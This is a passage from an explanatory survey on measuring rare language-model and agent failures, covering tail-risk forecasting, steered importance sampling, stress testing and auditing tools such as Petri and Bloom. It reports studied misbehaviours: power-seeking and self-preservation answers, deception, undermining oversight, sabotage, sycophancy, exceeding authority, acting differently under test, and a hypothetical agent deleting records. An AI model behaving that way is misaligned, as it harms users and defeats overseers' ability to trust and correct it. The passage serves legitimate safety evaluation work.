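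### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a continuous measure called the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to one fixed query shows the behaviour in question. Two queries may each have produced a hundred harmless answers, yet one may have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and the other one in a billion. The failure probability $p$ is the average elicitation probability over all the queries that a model will receive. Often, most of $p$ comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

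The method predicts the highest value that will occur when the model receives far more queries than the developer could test. For example, it can use 900 queries to forecast the highest value among 90,000.

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p_{\text{elicit}}$ of each of the 900 queries and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p_{\text{elicit}})$. The score rises with the probability.
2. Take the ten highest scores. About 1 in 900 queries scores at least as high as the first, 2 in 900 as high as the second, and so on.
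3. Plot the logarithm of these shares against the scores and fit a straight line by least squares: $\ln(\text{share}) = a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in 90,000 and convert the score found there back into a probability.

In general, the score that one query in $n$ exceeds is

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this shape here, but it has to be checked against the data.

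In a made-up example, the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-6}$, so the exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by the same factor. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a probability of $10^{-4.5}$, or about one in 32,000, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 2,400. A developer who has never seen a failure can therefore predict how many queries it will take for one to become likely.

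To test this, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries meant to obtain instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they usually fixed one exact harmful sentence and computed the probability that the model would produce it. This takes a single pass through the model, whereas measuring a probability of $10^{-8}$ by sampling would have taken far too many samples. They then split the queries into small evaluation sets and large "deployment" sets and compared each forecast with the highest probability in the deployment set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

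Of the forecasts from 900 evaluation queries to 90,000 deployment queries, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the share was 72%. Only 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safe. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same set of forecasts in which 72% were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer cannot tell in advance whether a given forecast will be close or far off.

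The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one response goes wrong when each query gets a single answer. This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure. For example, 90,000 queries with an elicitation probability of one in 100,000 each give a 59% chance of at least one failure. When made from 1,000 queries, these forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

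Measuring the probability of one specific sentence misses other wordings with the same meaning. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were still good, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

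Another experiment is closer to the shop vendor's problem. The queries were 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn one model into many different assistants, and the failure was choosing the power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 0.05 on average. It was off by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the evaluation set had made the bad answer the more likely one. A vendor with 100,000 shops could try the same method by treating each shop's instructions as a query. But choosing an answer from a list is very different from running a shop for ten weeks, and the researchers note that such answers might not reflect open-ended behaviour.

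*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) breaks down the error of this estimator and shows that it has a built-in tendency to overestimate risk in the typical case, which explains the excess of overestimates. Overestimating is the safer error, but the forecast can still be too low when the evaluation set misses a rare group of queries with a high failure rate, because the ten highest scores then come only from ordinary queries.

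The shop agent that deletes its records after one particular wording of the disk warning is an extreme case. If that wording occurs in one query in 10,000, a set of 900 queries has a 91% chance of missing it, while a deployment with 90,000 queries will almost certainly include it.

The 2026 paper's remedy is to fine-tune the model with an added loss term, the forecastability loss, to make its failures more predictable. In two proofs of concept, a password game played by a language model and a small grid world, this substantially reduced forecast error on held-out data without harming performance on the main task. A developer using this method would have to retrain a model to measure it.

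Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so their result applies to growth in the number of queries. They did not test what happens when users start asking for different things.

### Sampling from an altered model

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for each query, which is hard to measure when any harmful answer counts, because harmful answers can be rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes comply with. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000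 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. The figure rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

A judge model decided which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes could distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of the requests would show at least one "harmful" answer because of these errors alone. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge wrongly flags answers less often than that, at least for Olmo.

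Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the rates with fewer samples. They sampled answers from a deliberately unsafe version of each model, made by activation steering. This method averages the model's internal activations on safe examples and on unsafe ones, subtracts the safe average from the unsafe one, and adds the difference to the activations while the model writes. The steered model gives harmful answers more often, and the importance weights correct the estimate for this.

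Two adjustments help prevent extreme weights. The sampler can mix the steered model's next-token probabilities with the original model's, so that every answer the original could give remains possible. It can also use the steered model only for the opening tokens and the original for the rest, which keeps the number of factors in the weight small. The settings were chosen on 10% of the requests, using a version of the cross-entropy method.

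With this method, 500 to 1,000 samples matched the brute-force estimates from 10,000 plain samples. The researchers report that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. However, the brute-force estimate is unreliable for such rare answers, because 10,000 plain samples contain one on average and none 37% of the time. Agreement at that probability is therefore weaker evidence of the method's accuracy than agreement at 1%, where the brute-force estimate is based on about 100 harmful answers.

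The experiments also showed that rewording a request, even without intent to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be almost useless for estimating the risk in deployment. Angell and colleagues address this by applying extreme value theory to their estimates to predict the risk on requests they had not sampled, much as Jones and colleagues did.

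Steering needs examples of the behaviour, which may be hard to find if the failure is extremely rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this by changing the model's weights directly. They use gradient descent to search for a change that makes the failure more likely. In place of the failure itself, they optimise a smooth substitute that also rewards texts partway towards it. They penalise the altered model for departing too far from the original at each token. During training, they adjust this penalty according to the effective sample size, which drops when a few heavily weighted texts dominate the estimate.

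The researchers tested this on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion. They deliberately chose models that are tiny by current standards, because testing an estimator on hundreds of events means repeating each estimate many times. They constructed three families of events, more than 300 in all, whose probabilities they could estimate reliably by independent means. The rarest had a probability of one in a billion.

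The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation spent on training, for events that depend on whether certain tokens appear and have probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$. After training, an estimate on GPT-2 took only 128 samples. For events rarer than $10^{-7}$, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true value. This is much less precise than a relative error of 10%, but it is enough to easily distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

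Yang and colleagues chose this measure because the usual one, mean squared error, depends mostly on a few very large errors that a limited number of trials may miss. They also compared their method with that of Dorman and colleagues, which repeatedly rewrites the ending of one text. That method found no instances of events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000. Small changes to one text seldom lead to a completely different kind of failure.

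### Extrapolating from a less safe version

Developers often have an older or less safety-trained version of their model in which the failure is common. Logit path extrapolation uses this version to estimate the original model's failure rate without importance weights. The tester samples whole responses from a blend of the two models, combining their log-probabilities in a fixed proportion at each token, and counts the failures. After doing this for several proportions, the tester fits a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate and extends it to the original model.

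The line can give a wrong estimate if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the shop agent deletes the records with an over-broad filter once in 20,000 runs and by dropping the whole table once in 500,000, while its unsafe version nearly always drops the table. As the tester blends in more of the unsafe version, dropped tables will make up most of the failures counted. The extrapolation then gives a rate near one in 500,000, although the true rate is more than 25 times as high.

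*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a related method that takes less compute, for developers who have fine-tuned a model to remove a fault. The main example is code that compares two secret passwords. A safe comparison takes the same time whatever the input, but the running time of a plain equality test can reveal something about the secret. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write the safe version. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned model would typically fail even once in 2,000 runs, which was too few to tell whether the fine-tuning had helped. Finding out by counting failures took a few hundred thousand runs.

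ALE goes backwards along the change that the fine-tuning made. Let $p_M$ be the original model's probability for token $u$ after the text $h$, and $p_N$ the fine-tuned model's. Then

$$\log p_\alpha(u \mid h) = \log p_M(u \mid h) + \alpha\,\big[\log p_M(u \mid h) - \log p_N(u \mid h)\big] - \log Z_\alpha(h)$$

defines a family of models, where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the fine-tuned model and $\alpha = 0$ the original. Positive values go past the original, to models in which the fault is more common still.

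To choose a value, ALE generates a small number of responses at many values of $\alpha$ and measures how far each amplified model has moved from the original, which requires no judging. It then spends the whole labelling budget at one value, $\alpha^*$. The failures found there provide two numbers. One is the failure rate $\hat P_*$. The other is the slope $\hat s$, the average rate at which the log-probability of these failing responses changes with $\alpha$. The estimate at any other value $\beta$ is

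$$\hat P(\beta) = \hat P_*\, e^{(\beta - \alpha^*)\hat s}.$$

In the password example, 124 of 1,024 responses at $\alpha^* = 4.5$ were failures. The line must be extrapolated 5.5 units from there to reach the fine-tuned model. If the failure rate drops from 12% to one in 100,000 over that distance, a 10% error in the slope changes the estimated rate by a factor of about 2.6.

For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement, down to failure rates of about one in 100,000, using up to about 1,000 labelled responses. On short expressions, where the fault has only one form, importance sampling from the same responses was more accurate than extrapolation. On longer functions, the fault has several forms and the amplified model does not always reproduce them, so importance sampling sometimes had large errors. Extrapolation avoided those errors as long as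 the failure rate at $\alpha^*$ was not too close to 100%.

### Splitting partial responses and searching for prompts

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and change only which responses get finished. The model writes many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in the failure, gives each group about the same number of continuations, and divides the group's total weight equally among its continuations.

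For instance, if 5 of 100 partial stories look like they may turn toxic, the sampler continues 50 copies from those five and 50 from the other 95. Each copy in the first group has a weight of $0.05/50 = 0.001$. If 10 of them turn out toxic and no others do, the estimated rate is 1%, based on ten toxic stories instead of the one expected from 100 ordinary samples.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the tester forms the groups. Poor groups only make it noisier. This is an advantage over a badly chosen proposal, though a single estimate can still miss an entire kind of failure if no copy reaches it. The tester can also redefine the failure afterwards and reuse the same responses. The researchers formed the groups using the model's internal representations, which can predict whether a response will be safe when only a small part of it has been generated.

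*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also uses internal representations in place of a distance measure, and applies subset simulation to them. It uses labelled harmful and harmless examples to build a "ruler", a score for how close a conversation is to the failures. The method was tested on a population of users in which a small fraction are attackers trying to get around a model's safety training over five turns. The average error was 2.6% for attacker fractions of one in 1,000 and above. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28% either way, so the experiment can't show that the method is accurate to within 2.6%.

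Another difficulty is converting the probability that the ruler flags a case as close to failure into the probability of actual failure. The method multiplies the first probability by precision (the share of flagged cases that are real failures) divided by recall (the share of real failures that the ruler flags), both measured on labelled data from the target population. By definition, this ratio is the true failure probability divided by the probability of being flagged. The tester therefore needs a labelled sample that already contains much of the information for estimating the failure probability.

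These methods all require access to a model's internals, which users of commercial models seldom have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only the model's responses. RareTrap uses a second, open model to generate prompts from a short list of random numbers. It sends the prompts to the model under test and scores each response, for example by its length. Subset simulation then searches for numbers that lead to increasingly extreme responses. The researchers applied RareTrap to ten open models and, for excessively long responses, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

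The resulting probability holds only for the artificial distribution of prompts, and it changed substantially when the researchers generated the prompts with a different open model. They describe it as a controlled measure for comparing models and explicitly not as a rate to expect in deployment. A tester can do better if the inputs have a known form. For example, if only the names and numbers vary in a school arithmetic problem, the cross-entropy method can learn which values lead the model to a wrong answer. This method also needs only the model's outputs and a way to check them.

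| Method | What the tester needs | What varies between samples |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from the ten highest scores (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many responses to each query | Queries |
| Steered importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Internal activations, token probabilities, examples of safe and unsafe text | Responses to one query |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Weights that can be trained, a smooth substitute for the failure | Responses to one query |
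| Logit path extrapolation | Token probabilities from the model and a less safe version | Responses to one query |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Full token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | Responses, usually to one query |
| Weighted ensemble sampling (Liu and colleagues) | Internal representations, or a score for unfinished responses | Responses to one query |
| SCARCE (Wang and colleagues) | A model's internal representations, labelled failures | Conversations |
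| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Responses only, and a numerical measure of severity | Artificial prompts |

The shop's operator, who probably rents the model through an online service, can use the last method and perhaps the first. The model's developer could use any of them. If the operator needs a failure rate for a specific job, the developer may have to measure it.

### From one response to a ten-week run

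None of these experiments has a language model call a tool, read the reply and decide what to do next. Yang and colleagues open their paper with the danger of an agent that deletes a production database, but their experiments, like most of the others, keep one input fixed and look at the text that follows. SCARCE covers five-turn conversations. The pendulum experiment has 20 steps in which the surroundings change, but its actions are numbers.

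Part of the mathematics also applies to the shop agent. The environment's probabilities cancel in the importance weight, so the operator could weight the agent's runs without knowing how probable each reply from the courier service was. The probabilities of the agent's own tokens do not cancel, however, and steering only the opening tokens, as Angell and colleagues do, would help little in the shop, where the decision that causes the failure comes in week seven. A tester would have to let the agent work normally until the disk warning and alter the model only for the next few actions.

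The elicitation probability can also serve as a measurement within a run. Let $q(h_t)$ be the probability that the agent writes the fatal command at step $t$, given everything that has happened so far. If every run stops at its first failure, then

$$p = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} q(h_t)\Big],$$

where the sum covers the steps that the run reaches. A run without a failure thus still provides information. Suppose that 300 runs are clean, but that in one of them the probability of deletion was 0.3% just after the disk warning, and negligible everywhere else. Counting failures gives an upper bound of one in 100. Averaging the probabilities gives an estimate of $0.003/300$, or one in 100,000. That estimate rests on a single run and could easily be wrong by a factor of several, and the tester has to measure $q$ for every way of writing a deletion, which is the difficulty that Jones and colleagues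 met with their fixed sentence. It also fails if the dangerous histories are themselves rare. When the agent deletes records only after a mistaken note that it makes in one run in 10,000, then 300 runs will probably contain no such note, and every $q$ will look harmless.

Weighted ensemble sampling could produce more of these histories, because it copies promising partial runs and continues them. For an agent, the tester must copy the state of the shop as well as the text so far. This may be fairly easy with emulated tools, since the simulator's state is mostly text. An executable copy of the shop can often save and restore its database, but the tester can't rewind a live service outside the simulator.

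If one run in 100,000 fails, checking any such estimate by brute force would take about 10 million full-length runs. Researchers could test an estimator on shorter jobs or more common failures, but those tests would not show whether it still works when a mistake in week one causes damage in week seven.

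## Experiments on choosing which scenarios to simulate

The estimators in the previous section start from a given collection of inputs. Someone testing an agent first has to choose that collection, because there are far too many possible situations to try them all. This choice affects what the results can show.

| Selection rule | How the tester chooses scenarios | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|
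| Representative sampling | Draws them as often as they occur in deployment | The failure rate, or an upper bound if nothing fails |
| Coverage | Lists the features that can vary and tries every value or combination | How the agent behaves in each kind of situation on the list |
| Search | Uses each result to pick something closer to failure | That a failure is possible, and how it comes about |
| Generation by a language model | Has a model write scenarios from a description of a risk | Examples of failures, and a comparison of agents on the same scenarios |
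| Fault injection | Breaks one component on purpose | The failure rate when that component breaks |

Covering every pair of feature values can take far fewer runs than covering every combination. Suppose a shop scenario has five features, such as the payment provider, the refund policy and how the owner labels test orders, and each has four possible values. There are 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen scenarios include every pair of values from different features. If the agent always deletes the records when a certain disk warning appears and the owner labels test orders a certain way, one of the 16 runs will reveal it.

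A failure that needs three particular values together has only a one-in-four chance of appearing. If the agent fails one time in ten under that combination, the tester has to run the scenario 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Sixteen runs without a failure also provide no evidence about a sixth feature that nobody listed.

### Dividing the runs between ordinary and risky cases

A tester who knows which cases are risky can test them more heavily and still estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose the agent fails in 0.01% of runs in ordinary shops, which make up 99% of the total, and in 5% of runs in the remaining 1%, where the owner has mixed test orders with real ones. The overall rate is

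$$p = 0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.000599,$$

or about 6 in 10,000. If the tester draws 1,000 runs uniformly from all shops, the expected number of failures is 0.6, and there is a 55% chance of seeing none. The relative standard error is 129%.

Stratified sampling estimates the rate in each group separately and combines the results according to the groups' shares. With $W_h$ for the share of group $h$, $p_h$ for its failure rate and $n_h$ for the number of runs it receives,

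$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}.$$

For a fixed total number of runs, the variance is smallest when $n_h$ is proportional to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, a rule known as Neyman allocation. Here that product is 0.0099 for the ordinary shops and 0.0022 for the risky ones, so they should get 820 and 180 runs. The relative standard error drops to 64%. Uniform sampling would need about 4,100 runs to match that.

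The risky shops get only 18% of the runs, even though they cause 83% of the failures, because a small error in the ordinary shops' rate is multiplied by 0.99 in the overall estimate. A tester who used 990 runs on risky shops and ten on ordinary ones would see about 50 failures, which is excellent for finding out what goes wrong. But the resulting estimate of the overall failure rate would have sixteen times the variance of an estimate from uniform sampling.

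The best way to divide runs between the groups depends on their failure rates, which the tester doesn't know beforehand, but a rough guess is good enough. Even an equal split of 500 and 500 estimates the overall failure rate about as precisely as 2,900 uniform runs. An error in the groups' assumed shares of shops distorts the estimate more. If the tester assumes that 1% of shops have mixed orders but 2% do, the true failure rate is 11 in 10,000, and the estimate will still be around 6 in 10,000, however many runs the tester adds.

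### Predicting which cases are risky

Testers seldom have a list of risky cases. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, made one from the failures of earlier versions of the same agent. They tested a car in a driving simulator, where hitting a wall counted as failure, and a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. The fully trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to learn what its falls had in common. But it had fallen often earlier in training, and the training process had recorded the starting position each time. The researchers used these records to train a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting position and the stage of training.

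To search for a failure, the researchers drew many starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives medians over five agents for this search, and the number of episodes needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
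| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving: estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the amount of simulation needed by a factor of about 3,100 for finding a failure, but only 34 for estimating the failure rate. The reduction was smaller for estimation because an estimate must account for every kind of failure, while a search can stop after finding one of any kind.

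For the estimate, Uesato and colleagues drew starting positions with probability proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $P(x)$ is how common position $x$ is and $f(x)$ is its predicted risk, and corrected the result with importance weights. The square root comes from Neyman allocation, which uses $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and this is nearly $\sqrt{p}$ for small $p$. If two positions are equally common but one has 100 times the predicted risk, it gets ten times as many runs on average. The researchers could choose only where a run started, so they could not aim for the perfect proposal distribution, which draws only failing runs.

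They also tried a simpler method, rerunning the starting positions that had caused failures in training. It often beat random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid because the agent had learned to handle those positions while still falling from others. A software team that tests each release only on its past incidents can miss other failures in the same way.

The researchers acknowledge that this method depends on the earlier agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. That is plausible for one humanoid at two stages of training, but a shop agent rebuilt on a different language model may fail in quite different situations.

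Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, apply a similar idea to language models, but their method learns from the same model's failures on other prompts. They gave two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse or handle safely. Each model answered every prompt five times, and a separate 150 times to find failures that did not appear in the five answers.

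| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, 5 per prompt | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, 150 per prompt | 1,554 | 290 |

Five answers per prompt were plenty to estimate the average failure rate, but far too few to identify the prompts that could fail. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen gave five safe answers, 790 produced at least one unsafe answer in the longer test. For Gemma, 214 of 5,610 did.

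The researchers call a prompt unresolved if all five answers were safe. They trained a classifier on the five-answer results, using features of each prompt's wording and meaning, and ranked the unresolved prompts by predicted risk. The classifier had no access to the 150-answer results, or to other prompts with the same intent as the one it was scoring. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected in a random tenth. A tester could therefore find a quarter of Qwen's hidden failures with about 74,000 further answers instead of 738,000.

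Most of the classifier's gain came from the tendency of prompts that resemble known failures to fail too. The classifier found 2.5 times as many of Qwen's hidden failures as expected by chance, and ranking prompts by similarity to the nearest five that had already failed found 2.4 times as many.

The judge model is a weak point. It agreed with one of the researchers on only 80% of 200 answers, and the classifier may have partly learned which prompts confuse the judge. Most hidden failures were also outside the top tenth of scores, so a low score doesn't prove safety, as Broadwater and Broadwater caution.

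The experiment used single answers. For the shop, a tester might run 1,000 scenarios five times each, then rerun the scenarios that had no failures but most resemble those that did. That would help only if similar-looking shops fail alike.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing, which predates language-model agents, searches for failures within a run as well as among starting points. A learning program, called the adversary, controls the disturbances (everything random in the environment). It earns a reward for making the system fail through events that are as likely as possible. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes this method.

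1. The tester specifies which disturbances the adversary may choose and supplies $p(x \mid s)$, the probability of each disturbance $x$ in each state $s$.
2. At every step the adversary picks a disturbance, and the system under test reacts as it normally would.
3. The adversary receives $\log p(x \mid s)$ for its choice, so an improbable disturbance costs it more than a common one.
4. When the run ends, the adversary gets a large bonus if the system has failed. If not, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, a measure of how far the run stayed from failure.
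5. The adversary repeats this thousands of times, moving towards choices that earned more, and the tester keeps the run with the highest total.

Summing the logarithms of the probabilities over a run gives the logarithm of their product, so the failing run with the highest total is the most likely one. The adversary doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. It can choose seeds for the random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly, and it can return to an earlier state by replaying the same seeds.

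Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the collision warning system TCAS. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction from the system. It simulated 2,000 flights for each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near-collision in 18 of the encounters. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to react, so the pilot told to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft. The researchers passed their findings to the development team.

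The 18 near-collisions in 100 encounters can't be read as a failure rate, because the encounters were chosen as likely to end in a near-collision and the adversary then searched for ways to cause one. In 75 million simulated encounters from a standard test set, a different version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 3.6 of every 10,000. The search may also have missed possible near-collisions in the other 82 encounters, so those aren't guaranteed to be safe.

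A differential version runs the new and old systems in separate simulators on the same seeds, and rewards the adversary when only the new system fails. This could be more useful than an ordinary search for an operator deciding whether to update an agent, because it looks for what the update has made worse.

Critics object that such a search finds failures that will never happen in practice. A driving simulator can always produce a collision if another car may swerve into the lane at the last moment, and that reveals little about how well the automated driver drives. The reward for likely events is meant to address this, but it depends on the probabilities in step 1. Some of the near-collisions in the aircraft study required a pilot to manoeuvre against the instruction before complying, which real pilots do not normally do.

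*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) shows even more clearly that the most likely failure depends on the assumed model of behaviour. It simulates a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The pedestrian's acceleration follows a bell curve centred on zero, so on average people keep walking as they were. The researchers chose the curve's width to encourage pedestrians to move across the street. The collision they identify as most likely is therefore the most likely only if pedestrians move this way and ignore the approaching car. The researchers leave a more realistic model to future work.

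Even with exact probabilities, a tester can't judge how common a failure is from its most likely run alone. A failure that can happen in a million slightly different ways may be much more common overall than one that can happen in only one way, even if that one way is more likely than any of the million. To estimate how often a failure happens, the tester has to sample many failing runs and reweight them.

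Sarkar and Czarnecki tested a way to search for scenarios in which one car cuts in front of another. They sorted drivers into eight styles, according to how much each cared about distance, time to collision and speed. The search first looked for the style most likely to cause trouble, then for the worst settings within that style. It was about 10,000 times as fast as plain sampling and 33% faster than the cross-entropy method. Testers also learn which style of driving causes the trouble, which they couldn't learn from a probability alone.

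Likelihood is the wrong standard for choosing scenarios when someone is trying to cause the failure. A customer who wants an undeserved refund will try one wording after another, and once somebody finds one that works, the agent may receive it every day, even if it appears in none of last year's logs.

### Scenarios written by language models

The adversary for a language-model agent is now often another language model. It can invent a customer, a tool and a plausible reason to hurry without the tester having to describe them in numbers.

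Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool of this kind. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore, and an auditor model turns it into a conversation with the model under test. The auditor can send messages, set the system prompt, invent tools and write their outputs, write the start of the model's answer, and roll the conversation back to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript on several scales from 0 to 1.

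Petri's auditor tested 14 leading models using 111 seed instructions. It brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, cooperation with harmful requests, and whistleblowing, in which a model reports supposed wrongdoing on its own initiative. The current version has over 170 seed instructions, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

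Rolling back helps the auditor find failures but makes its success rate hard to interpret. If a model misbehaves in one continuation out of ten, an auditor that can try ten continuations will find at least one failure about 65% of the time. Extreme situations also tend to look staged, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. It also added 70 new scenarios.

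*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures a single behaviour, whereas Petri explores many at once. It starts from a researcher's description of the behaviour, generates scenarios that might bring it out, and reports how often it appears and how severe it is. The first results covered 16 models and four behaviours. Storyboard18's *Anthropic launches Bloom to study real-world AI behaviour* lists these as delusional sycophancy (going along with a user's delusions), sabotage over a long task when told to commit it, self-preservation, and a bias in the model's own favour.

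Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom and found that its scores correlated strongly with labels they had assigned by hand, and that it reliably distinguished ordinary models from ones deliberately made to misbehave. These results are good reasons to trust Bloom for comparing models, but they don't show how often a behaviour would appear in real conversations.

Jia and colleagues, whose building-permit example appeared earlier, combine generation with coverage. They divide an agent's possible failures into five broad types and 16 subcategories, such as exceeding its authority or drifting away from its task. For each subcategory:

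1. People write a specification of the failure, the limits on the agent's authority, and the safe and risky paths it could take.
2. Experts write seven complete scenarios as examples.
3. GPT-5.4 writes 100 more in the same format.
4. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, helps to score the candidates, and the selection keeps 60 that cover the main risks without too many similar settings or tools.

With the seven examples, this gives 67 scenarios per subcategory. Experts inspected a sample of the generated scenarios. During a run, GPT-5.4 also plays the user and adapts each message to what the agent has just done. This resembles adaptive stress testing, except that the adversary is not penalised for being implausible.

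Failure rates differed widely between agents, and several agents failed in over 70% of runs. Misleading information, instability over long tasks and drifting objectives each caused failures in more than 60% of runs. A warning about the agent's limits reduced the failure rate for most types of risk, and an operator could start using such a warning immediately.

GPT-5.4 wrote the scenarios and the tools, played the user and was the main judge, so a risk that this model tends to overlook could be missed at every stage. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of three other judge models and of people, which can reveal wrong verdicts but not risks missing from the scenarios. The standard limit of four turns is also short for a test of long tasks. A check on 180 scenarios allowed ten turns, a hundredth of the shop agent's 1,000 actions.

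The average of 47.1% unsafe runs depends on giving all 16 subcategories equal weight. An agent that failed in 70% of the scenarios in one subcategory and 40% in each of the others would average about 42%. If nine-tenths of the difficult cases in an office came from that first subcategory, the same agent's average would be 67%.

### Breaking one component at a time

In fault injection, the tester makes a component fail and watches how the agent copes. The shop's operator could make the payment server time out, cut off a tool's reply halfway, or give the agent last week's stock figures. Some faults would make any agent fail, so the tester needs a way to tell those failures from ones caused by the agent's own mistakes.

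Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, compares the language model Llama 3 with a scripted controller in a simulated room, where a robot arm has to pick up a block and put it somewhere else. Llama 3 plans the movements in one set of 75 runs, and a fixed script plans them in another, with the same random seeds, block positions and faults. When both fail, the cause is probably physical, but when only Llama 3 fails, the cause is in the planning.

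The faults were a delayed camera image, a slipping grip, both of these together, a target out of the arm's reach, and damage to the text of the plan. Overall, the script succeeded in 64% of runs and the language model in 44%. Both succeeded in the same 33 of the 60 runs where the plan was not damaged.

The whole difference came from the 15 runs with damaged plans, where the script always succeeded and the language model never did. The experiment's design built in this gap, because the language model's plan passes through a text format, which the fault corrupts, while the script sends its plan directly to the controller, bypassing the fault. Joy therefore attributes the gap to the interface, not the model's reasoning. To compare how well the two recover, both would have to send their plans through the same channel.

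The identical results on the other faults are more informative, but they come from one model on one simple task. Even with no disagreements in 60 matched pairs, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 5%.

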